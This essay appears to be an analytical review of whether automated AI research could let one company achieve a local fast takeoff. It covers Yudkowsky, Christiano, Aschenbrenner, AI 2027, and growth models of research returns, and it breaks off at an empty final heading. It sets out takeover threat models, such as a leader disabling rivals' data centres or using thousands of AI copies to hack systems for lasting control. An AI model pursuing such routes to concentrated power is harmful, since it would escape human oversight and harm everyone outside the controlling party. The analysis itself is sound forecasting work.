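# Whether automated AI research has revived the case for a local fast takeoff

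## What a local fast takeoff is, and why fewer people expected one by 2024

In AI, a takeoff is the period in which systems go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, too short for society to react. In a local takeoff, one project gets far ahead of any rival. In a local fast takeoff, a company or government programme could begin the year with AI about as capable as its competitors' and end it with systems that nobody else can match.

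People who expect a local fast takeoff usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies the term even when humans still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. A company can therefore truthfully report recursive self-improvement even if nothing like a takeoff follows.

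The idea of a local fast takeoff goes back to the 1960s and appeared in much of the early writing on the dangers of advanced AI. By the early 2020s, many people who had worried about it expected gradual progress spread across several companies, though some kept the older view. Since 2024, scenarios in which one company automates its own research have reopened the question.

### Speed and concentration

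"Local fast takeoff" combines two claims that people often argue as one. "Fast" refers to how long AI takes to go from human-level to vastly superhuman, and "local" refers to how concentrated control of the resulting AI is. Either claim can be true without the other.

| | One project far ahead | Several projects close together |
|---|---|---|
| **Months or less** | One company automates its research, accelerates and leaves its rivals behind (a local fast takeoff) | All the leading companies accelerate at about the same time, because they use similar methods and advances leak quickly |
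| **Years or decades** | One company compounds a modest edge year after year, or becomes the only one able to pay for the next model | Systems improve step by step, and many companies and countries share in each step |

The slow, concentrated case gets the least attention, but it can still produce a large lead. Suppose one company's systems improve threefold every year and everybody else's improve twofold. After one year the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.5, which hardly anyone would notice. After ten years it is ahead by a factor of about 58, though no single month would have looked like an explosion. The danger in the fast, shared case is that governments get no time to respond, although rival companies can still check one another.

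Speed does make concentration more likely. Suppose a leader's research suddenly starts to run ten times as fast, and a rival is six months behind. By the time the rival reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader has made another five years' worth of progress at the old pace. This example makes the large assumption that the rival learns nothing from the leader in those six months. Ord argues more generally that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, and so favour a winner-take-all outcome.

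### The older expectation

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) gave the argument its first well-known form. The mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the passage that makes this argument, Good gives no timetable and does not specify how many people would own such machines.

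Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued for a local fast takeoff in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky based his argument for speed on a comparison with compound interest. An investor who makes a constant investment in bonds gains a constant amount each year (y = m·t). If the investor reinvests the returns, dy/dt = m·y and the total grows exponentially. He argued that human science was like the constant investment, because discoveries accumulate but the brain that makes them stays the same. An AI that rewrites its own design would be like the investor who reinvests. Since technology already grew exponentially with unchanging brains, a self-improving AI should either progress much faster or, if its improvements fail to yield further improvements, quickly stall.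 Smooth progress between these extremes would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

His case for concentration rested on the fact that AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that nobody could transfer what one program had learned to another. Any improvements an AI made to itself, and the further improvements those made possible, would therefore stay inside it.

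Based on past jumps in economic growth, Hanson expected that sometime in the coming century the world economy would start growing two or three orders of magnitude faster, after a transition of several years. He also accepted that the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly. For him "the real sticking point" was locality, meaning that one project could pull far ahead of the rest. He thought this unlikely if developers share standards and their systems improve mostly by accumulating content. A project would need many deep insights into architecture in quick succession, and Hanson saw no sign of this in actual AI research. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough.

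The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary used in later debate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* lists his categories, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what people now call fast would have counted as moderate. He wrote the rate of improvement as optimization power, the effort that goes into the problem, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to make the system smarter by adding effort. Takeoff is fast if AI adds effort much more quickly than the problem gets harder.

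Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other means sufficient for complete world domination. In the thread under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed there that very fast change could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change, so on his view the case for expecting one project to dominate depended almost entirely on speed.

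### Why it lost ground

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, then argued against a fast takeoff. He reasoned that somebody will build a slightly worse general AI first, because it is easier to build. That AI would already transform the world, adding almost as much economic growth and military power as the full version would. Whoever finishes the full version would then face many near-equivalents. The same argument applies to self-improvement, since a cruder AI would also improve itself, earlier and more slowly. Christiano's economic marker for a slow takeoff is that the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

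Evolution is a counterexample because human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans have enormously more power over the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected for technological power, whereas developers select for usefulness at every stage, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would already be highly useful. This seems right about commercial AI, but it is weaker as a claim about research ability, where an AI that does most of the job and one that does all of it could have very different effects on the pace of progress.

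People also read more into the essay than it contains. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double, so a four-year doubling would still be the most drastic economic change in history. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticized the word "slow" for this reason and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano's labels also combined how abrupt progress would be with where it would happen. "Fast" meant a breakthrough inside a small group, and "slow" meant a continuous acceleration across the wider economy or a large firm. Readers who came to expect smooth progress could therefore stop worrying about concentration without examining it separately.

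Events then seemed to bear him out. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its developers add computing power. The relationship is a power law, error ∝ C^(−α), where C is computing power and α is a small positive constant, so every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same percentage. A company and its competitors could roughly forecast its next model from the budget for it. That left less room for a secret insight to turn a weak system into a powerful one overnight. But the law covers average prediction error, and particular skills can still appear abruptly. It also describes progress with human researchers and a growing stock of chips, so it leaves open what happens once AI does the research.

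Scale was also expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A small, unnoticed team could no longer compete, because a serious contender had to raise capital, sell products and buy chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else. But high costs also favor a local takeoff in some ways, because they reduce the number of competitors and mean that a leader would start from a larger base. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. If a billion-dollar team needs a 10,000-fold gain to outproduce the world, a project that spends $100 billion needs about a hundredfold gain.

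Finally, the companies stayed close in capability. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. About a year later Anthropic and Google were selling models with comparable benchmark scores, and in July 2024 Meta released one whose trained parameters anyone could download. All of them built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Yudkowsky had argued that improvements would stay within one project because each project would use a different architecture, but that barrier had mostly gone. These developments did not test his argument about speed, because nobody had yet fully automated AI research.

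### How companies build and improve a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable in the world, starts as a neural network with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the error. Chan and colleagues write that current training runs can last three months or more. Pre-training produces a base model, which developers then refine in post-training.

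Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from one post-training method, which Salvaggio (2026) describes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, and when it succeeds, further training makes similar text more likely. Salvaggio doubts that progress on checkable tasks carries over to the other abilities that self-improvement would need, such as finding new directions. Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about AI research itself, because an AI agent can change something, run a test and see whether it helped.

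AI progress comes from compute, which grows through more chips, better chips and longer training runs, and from software, which covers algorithms, data, code and the way a company organises its research. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* combines the two as effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. A company that trains its next model with four times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has used twelve times the effective compute. New chips and data centres take years to build, as Chan and colleagues point out, while a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. This is why there is interest in a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration that comes from software alone while the stock of chips stays the same.

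Ord writes the core of that loop as L = C·A, where L is the amount of AI labour, C is the compute a company devotes to running AI researchers, and A is their computational efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next doubling. Ord adds that this describes a labour explosion, with more workers of the same quality. That makes it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

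Research needs computing power as well as labour, though. A researcher at an AI company who has an idea for, say, a better training recipe writes the code, launches a small run, waits, finds the bug that spoiled it, reads the results, and argues with colleagues over whether the gain is real and worth a larger test. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one, so promising ideas go through tests of increasing size before they reach the final training run. The computing power used for this testing, called experiment compute, comes from the same chips the company needs for final training runs, AI workers and paying customers. A company with a million AI researchers could therefore find that most of them were waiting for chips to run their experiments.

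How much this would matter depends on whether experiments must grow along with the models. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they do not know whether experiments do need it. Researchers may learn little from small runs about what works at the largest scale, but they can already extrapolate from very small ones, and more research might improve the extrapolation.

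### Three tests

Whether automated research has revived the case for a local fast takeoff comes down to three questions:

1. Is the self-improvement loop strong enough to accelerate without more chips?
2. Would the acceleration be fast?
3. Would it stay in one company?

The usual measure of the loop's strength is the returns to research effort, written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Suppose AI has replaced every human researcher, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If r is above 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes less than a doubling of cumulative input. Twice as many workers supply that input, so the doubling arrives sooner than the last one. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and progress fades. The measure already includes the tendency of good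 ideas to get harder to find, but it does not by itself include a shortage of experiment compute or tasks that AI cannot yet do.

An accelerating loop can still be slow in calendar time. Ord calls the time each round of the loop takes the generation time, and he shows that while it stays fixed, growth cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the gain per round. If every generation needs a three-month training run, there can be only four generations a year. Developers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving one model in post-training, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far that can go. Even if AI's abilities leap in months, hospitals, factories and armies could take years to make use of them.

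How concentrated a takeoff is depends on the leader's head start, how much its progress speeds up, and how quickly its advances reach others. Hanson's 2008 list of factors is still a useful checklist. Gaps between competitors widen when earlier wins provide resources for later ones and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They narrow when competitors can see and copy one another's work, share standards, or depend on one another for inputs. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Today's AI companies share an architecture, suppliers and a pool of staff, which narrows gaps, but each can also use its product immediately to help build the next version, which widens them.

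## The argument that one company could automate its research and pull far ahead

Most current arguments for a local fast takeoff follow the same outline. A company trains an AI that can do the work of its own researchers, runs a huge number of copies and uses them to build better AI. Its progress speeds up, and because it does this before its rivals, a small lead becomes a large one. The two most detailed versions focus much more on whether research would speed up than on whether one company would keep the benefit.

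### One hundred million automated researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for the speed-up in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI about as capable as an expert human. He knew frontier research from working as a researcher at OpenAI, which fired him that April, he says for seeking outside comments on a safety document. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, so he also had a financial interest in the conclusion.

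He first argues that AI only has to do the job of an AI researcher, who works entirely on a computer, and need not master robotics or laboratory biology. He adds that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output.

He then counts the workers:

1. By 2027 he expects fleets of tens of millions of chips, measured in units of Nvidia's A100, at a cost of about $1 per chip per hour.
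2. At the 2024 price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, $1 buys about 33,000 tokens (fragments of text), so such a fleet could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour.
3. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing gives the equivalent of nearly 200 million people.
4. He keeps half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

The inputs are uncertain because a selling price is a crude guide to running costs and nobody knows how many tokens an hour of human research is worth. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's 2026 compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. That lower bound may be far below Aschenbrenner's figure, but both are far larger than the few thousand researchers such a company employs.

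Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This would be a tenfold acceleration, far smaller than the millionfold increase in labour. Algorithms had been getting about half an order of magnitude, or roughly three times, more efficient each year. A decade on that trend would make them 100,000 times more efficient, a gain about as large as the scale-up from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

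He considers the shortage of experiment compute the most serious obstacle. He replies that companies try most ideas on small models first, and that colleagues at AI companies told him most projects could use three to ten times less compute by avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments. AI trained on the results of millions of experiments might predict the results of many others without running them. Efficiency gains would also free chips for more experiments.

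Aschenbrenner found one objection from his friend James Bradbury especially compelling. Universities employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies do most of the work that advances frontier algorithms. If labour limited progress, the academics should contribute far more. Aschenbrenner answers that most academics worked on the wrong topics and did not know the many unpublished details of how companies train their models. He also points to Google DeepMind, which was rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI but no great lead in algorithms.

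These answers also matter for concentration, although he does not use them that way. If outsiders contribute little because they lack in-house knowledge, that knowledge is valuable and hard to acquire, which would help a leader stay ahead. The Google example suggests that extra chips alone do not produce a lead.

Aschenbrenner also gives a slower version, in which the last parts of the job are hard to automate. AI speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, more than 3 times a year later, and 10 times or more in 2028 or 2029. Partial automation gives limited gains because the remaining human tasks slow the whole process. Even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself, he thinks the one-time jump from hundreds of researchers to 100 million would produce several orders of magnitude of progress.

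Little of this argument concerns rivals. Near the end of the chapter he argues that whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, might be able to overthrow the US government, and he compares them to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. This assumes that only one party has superintelligence, which the calculation about researchers does not establish.

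### The stages in AI 2027

Rivals play a much larger part in AI 2027 (April 2025), a month-by-month scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, decides to build AI that is good above all at AI research. The scenario tracks a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in three weeks without AI.

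| Date in the story | OpenBrain's position | Multiplier | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps staff write code | 1.5 | Other companies are 3 to 9 months behind |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at research engineering | 3 | DeepCent, China's leading company, was about six months behind in mid-2026 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human coders | 4 | DeepCent has Agent-2, which Chinese spies stole in February |
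| June 2027 | AI does nearly all the research, and most staff can no longer contribute | 10 | |
| August 2027 | The White House recognises an intelligence explosion | 25 | DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research | 50 | DeepCent is still two months behind |

The research speedup is small relative to the size of the AI workforce. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which in the scenario are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because coding is one part of it and the rest still takes time. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, but a shortage of compute for experiments limits the research speedup to about 50 times. These speedups also exclude growth in computing power, which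 continues at its usual rate, so a tenfold research speedup makes total AI progress only about five times as fast.

The numbers for the later stages come from *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) that defines four milestones. The first is a coder as good as the best human but faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers, and the second is a researcher of the same kind. The third is a superintelligent researcher, far better than any human researcher, and the fourth is artificial superintelligence, far better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans alone, with a fixed stock of chips, would need to get from one milestone to the next, and then use the multiplier to shorten that time.

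| Milestone | Multiplier | Median time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
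| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

Going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher would take nineteen years of human work, or about nine months at 25 times normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. In the simulation, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during this step, and the median time is 0.3 years. This result depends almost entirely on the multipliers.

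Kokotajlo and Lifland have thin evidence for their speedup estimates. For a superhuman coder, they guessed ranges for several kinds of saving, such as wasting less compute and running smaller experiments. Multiplying these gave 5.8, which they rounded down to 5. For a superhuman researcher, they tried three methods and settled on 25. Listing the separate savings gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. A chain of survey questions gave 26. It used an informal poll of six AI safety researchers about how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down, and answers from eight acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about how much faster a company would move if everyone were as good as its best researcher. A survey of five current or former employees of frontier companies gave 24 after two adjustments. The agreement between 24 and 26 is less reassuring because both figures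 include the same estimate of the value of top researchers.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the AI 2027 scenario in a livelier style, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that the supplements turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. The supplements do make the reasoning explicit enough to criticize, which most predictions about AI do not. But in December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. That same month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had.

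Each stage of AI 2027 follows from the one before without any magical step, so a sceptic has to say which link fails. Still, a coherent scenario may be improbable, and adding detail makes it more vivid but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11 percent. Kokotajlo's team accepts part of this, since it thinks the 2027 stages could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

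According to AI 2027's website, the team also tested its thinking in more than 30 runs of a role-playing exercise, with participants who included AI company researchers and congressional staffers. The exercise opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it. It can therefore show how people might react once the loop has started, but not whether the loop would start. Chan and colleagues make a more careful version of the same claim. They find a "coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence, but say productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger one.

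### Why a software explosion could be the most concentrated kind

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, links the type of feedback loop to the distribution of power. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software. In an AI-technology explosion, AI must also design better chips. A full-stack explosion also requires AI and robots to build the chips and the factories.

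A feedback loop that runs through more of the industry involves more parties. A full-stack explosion needs chip designers, chip factories, power stations, raw materials and makers of specialised equipment, spread over many firms and several countries. Each firm could charge for its contribution or withhold it, and would gain resources as the explosion went on. A software explosion, by contrast, could happen inside one company's existing data centres without anyone else's permission or cooperation, and outsiders might not notice for months.

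However, a software explosion doesn't change how many chips each company has. In AI 2027, OpenBrain holds 20 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027. To outweigh everyone else combined, it would need software that gets more than four times as much out of each chip as theirs does. On Aschenbrenner's trend of half an order of magnitude a year, that takes a lead of about 14 months of ordinary progress. A company with 5 percent of the chips would need software 19 times as efficient, or a lead of about two and a half years.

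### What happens to a lead of four months

Suppose a company is four months ahead of its only rival. If it then does research at twice its normal speed for a year while the rival's speed stays the same, it makes 24 months of ordinary progress and the rival makes 12. The lead grows from 4 months to 16.

Suppose instead that the rival gets the same speed-up four months later, when it reaches the point where the leader accelerated. In those four months the leader has made eight months of ordinary progress. Both then run at double speed, so the lead stays at eight months of ordinary progress. At ten times normal speed, it would stay at 40 months. In both cases the rival is still four calendar months behind.

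A follower four months behind on the same path lacks whatever progress the leader made in the last four months. If the leader keeps accelerating, the gap in capability keeps growing even though the delay stays fixed. Whether the takeoff counts as local therefore depends on whether the lead is measured in time or in capability. Two companies four months apart are in a close race by the calendar, but if the leader's research runs at ten times the normal pace, those four months contain more than three years of normal progress in algorithms. On Aschenbrenner's trend, that would make the leader's algorithms nearly 50 times as efficient, so it could do almost 50 times as much with the same chips.

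Such a lead lasts only while progress continues. Kokotajlo's team points out in AI 2027 that a multiplier of 100 would soon run into diminishing returns and physical limits. The cost of training a given model might halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it levelled off. A rival four months behind would reach the same plateau four months later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to do something the rival cannot undo, such as disabling its data centres or taking control of the chip supply. Chan and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations, for instance in cyberspace, into a decisive one.

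The rivalry in AI 2027 follows the same arithmetic. DeepCent starts about six months behind, when OpenBrain's multiplier is around 1.5 to 2, so the gap equals nine to twelve months of ordinary algorithmic progress. By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind. But OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 10 to 25 in those two months, so the gap now equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress. The capability gap has at least roughly doubled even though the calendar gap has shrunk to a third. American officials in the story worry that a six-month lead might leave an opponent blind and defenceless, while OpenBrain's managers argue against a pause because DeepCent is just two months behind. Both fears are reasonable, and the scenario is much closer to a tight race than its reputation as a story of runaway success suggests.

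### What would widen the lead

**Keeping the best model in-house.** If the leader uses its best model only for its own research, rivals cannot use it, study it or copy its outputs. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 and Agent-3, and sells only a cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3 once trailing companies begin to approach its January level. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson said that companies might make this normal once internal AI drives most of their progress. The counterargument is that hiding the best model is expensive, because a company's valuation depends on investors believing that it has the best technology. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training-data startup Mechanize, said of better hidden models, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Researchers whom Transformer interviewed around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 mostly thought that internal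 models were at most one release ahead.

This was a fair description of 2025, but it assumes that serving customers is worth more to a company than faster research. That is probably true at a research multiplier of 1.5. At 10, each chip that serves customers would take a lot away from research, and a company with patient investors might stop selling access for a while. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use the relevant systems internally, so substantial automation could happen out of public view.

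A better model speeds up work on the next one, so an early lead produces further gains. The counterargument is that rivals' gains compound too, and that returns diminish as the easy ideas run out. When both sides accelerate, the capability gap between them widens, but the follower falls further behind in time only if its research speeds up less than the leader's. Whether this feedback loop can sustain itself depends on the returns to research effort, which growth models try to estimate.

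OpenBrain tries to protect its secrets by limiting knowledge of Agent-2's full abilities to a small group and later requiring security clearances for anyone who works on its models. But Kokotajlo's team also writes that many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and that OpenBrain employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. Aschenbrenner expects AI research to be easy to automate partly because great advances have been as simple as one extra term in an equation, but discoveries that simple are also easy to leak, since they fit in a text message. A large collection of small improvements would be easier to keep secret than one brilliant idea, because no one person could remember them all.

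**A larger share of chips.** Extra chips would let a leader run more researchers and more experiments. In the scenario, the White House considers using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of world computing power from 20 to 50 percent. It would increase concentration more than anything else in the story, but the government would have to choose to do it, and the other companies would fight it. Otherwise the leader has to outbid rivals who are also rich, and more chips may not be enough to pull away. Google was rumoured to have more chips than its rivals in 2024 and did not pull ahead of them.

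### What would close it

The leading companies use similar methods, so the others would probably automate research within months of the first. This is a strong argument against one company getting years ahead, but a weak answer to the worry about what a company could do in four months, because automated research would move so fast that even a short lead would mean a large difference in capability.

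**Staff moves.** Researchers take ideas with them when they change companies, and Transformer noted that Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to attract them. Automation reduces this spread of ideas. When OpenBrain dismisses employees who fail its security checks, it loses little because AI does most of the work. A rival that hired one of them would also learn less than it would have two years earlier, because most staff by then can barely follow the research.

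In AI 2027, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy OpenBrain's Agent-2. About 25 servers each send out roughly 4 percent of the file, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The scenario's security supplement treats both stolen models and leaked secrets as likely. So the scenario that people cite most often for a runaway leader assumes that the leader cannot protect its main asset. Theft still doesn't close the gap. Months later, DeepCent has Agent-2 running and has trained it further, but it moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. OpenBrain also improves its security after the theft, so DeepCent has to train its own models from then on. The faster the leader advances, the faster a stolen model loses its value.

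Distillation lets a company acquire part of a better model's ability, without stealing anything, by training its own model on the better model's answers. Because this requires access to those answers, distillation keeps publicly sold models close together but doesn't work on a model that the leader keeps to itself. A leader can shut off distillation more easily than any other way of closing the gap.

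All frontier AI companies buy chips from the same few suppliers, which have a strong incentive to keep several large customers. The market is also too large for one company to corner, so no company can quickly pull far ahead by buying up the supply. But a software explosion needs no new chips, so equal access to them would not prevent it. Equal access would matter more in a longer takeoff, where companies must keep expanding their data centres to stay at the frontier.

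Several of these channels weaken as the leader speeds up. Distillation and staff moves have kept the companies close, but distillation depends on companies selling their best models, and staff moves depend on people doing the research. Automation does less to weaken theft or independent discovery by rivals with similar tools. A small gap between public models today is therefore only partial evidence about the gap after one company has automated its research.

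### Reaching rivals and reaching the economy

People use "diffusion" to mean two things. An advance can spread from the leading company to its competitors, which makes a takeoff less local. It can also spread into hospitals, factories and offices, which determines how soon it changes the world. A method might reach every frontier company in three months and still take 20 years to reach most hospitals.

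In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish among progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and the adoption of those applications. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. They expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades too, even if the methods improve quickly.

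Much of this is compatible with a fast takeoff inside a company. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation and other frictions might delay the wider economic effects, and says that people may still be getting ordinary haircuts while the explosion happens. His argument requires only that one small, digital industry automate itself, and that industry's managers know the work and badly want it automated. Transformer reports a further argument from Narayanan that also applies inside the laboratory, which is that AI needs information about the real world that reasoning cannot supply. Davidson replies that in AI research the companies produce the relevant data themselves. His reply is convincing for tasks such as making training cheaper, where a quick test shows whether a change worked, but less convincing for training an AI to run a hospital or win a war.

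Slow adoption also weakens the case that a leader would gain decisive power. A company whose AI is three years ahead still has to turn that lead into money, weapons or political control, which normally requires cooperation from people who work at human speed. Hacking is one exception, because thousands of copies of Agent-2 can search for weaknesses in computer systems at the same time without the systems' owners having to adopt anything. A lead of a few months could be enough if hacking or something similar can give the leader lasting control. Otherwise, rivals probably have time to catch up before most of the economy has changed.

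## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Several researchers have used equations from growth economics to study whether automated research would speed itself up. In most of their models, this depends on whether the returns to research effort, r, are above 1.

### Why the threshold is 1

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the total research that has gone into it, with both starting at 1.

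1. By the definition of r, A = R^r. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient.
2. Once AI has replaced every human researcher and the stock of chips stays fixed, the research done each month is proportional to A. In symbols, dR/dt = cA, where c is a constant.
3. R therefore grows at the rate cA/R. Because A = R^r, A grows r times as fast as R, at the rate g = rcA/R.
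4. Since R = A^(1/r), this becomes g = rc·A^(1 − 1/r).

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r), so growth speeds up only if r is above 1.

| r | Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by | The next doubling takes | Time to a thousandfold gain if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 35% longer | About 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | The same time | 10 months |
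| 1.2 | 1.12 | 11% less time | About 6 months |
| 1.9 | 1.39 | 28% less time | About 3.5 months |

At 0.7, progress never stops, but after ten doublings of efficiency the growth rate has fallen to a twentieth of its initial value. At exactly 1, the workforce grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of the research, so efficiency grows exponentially. At 1.2, growth accelerates slowly at first, but the formula reaches infinite efficiency after about nine months, so it must stop applying before then. At 1.9, the tenth doubling takes less than two days.

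Over a limited range, the threshold matters less than people often suppose. With a first doubling of one month, a thousandfold gain takes about 12 months if r is 0.95 and about 9 months if r is 1.05. Growth eventually fades at the lower value and explodes at the higher one, but a government coping with the first year would hardly notice the difference, and the length of the first doubling would matter much more.

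The calculation rests on some strong assumptions:

- AI does every part of the research, so nothing waits for a human.
- Twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, with no losses from duplicated effort.
- Experiment compute never runs short, even though the stock of chips is fixed.
- The value of r stays the same however efficient the software becomes.
- Each improvement reaches the AI researchers at once, without a training run in between.

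All five make progress look faster than it would be. Counting only how many researchers the chips can run makes it look slower, because AI could also become smarter.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, includes a toy version of this loop. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the total never exceeds eight months. These two cases correspond to an r of about 0.63 and 1.7.

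Eth and Davidson assume that each doubling of research produces a constant number of doublings of efficiency. They argue that a field with many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others, should show roughly this pattern. Transistors and solar panels became cheaper in a similar way for decades as cumulative production grew, though that evidence concerns production rather than research. Eth and Davidson say that an error in this assumption could overturn their analysis.

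They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if the stock of chips stays fixed, but that nobody can be confident either way. Much of the doubt is about r, because *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for three kinds of AI software that fall on both sides of 1.

Eth and Davidson also show that even a fizzle could bring worryingly fast progress. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They liken this to the recent yearly gain from software, chips and spending combined, but it would start from AI that can already do its developers' jobs.

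The first doubling might take longer, however, because early systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts, although the computing time needed would fall as software improved. Aschenbrenner assumes otherwise in his figure of 100 million automated researchers.

### Simulating the first year

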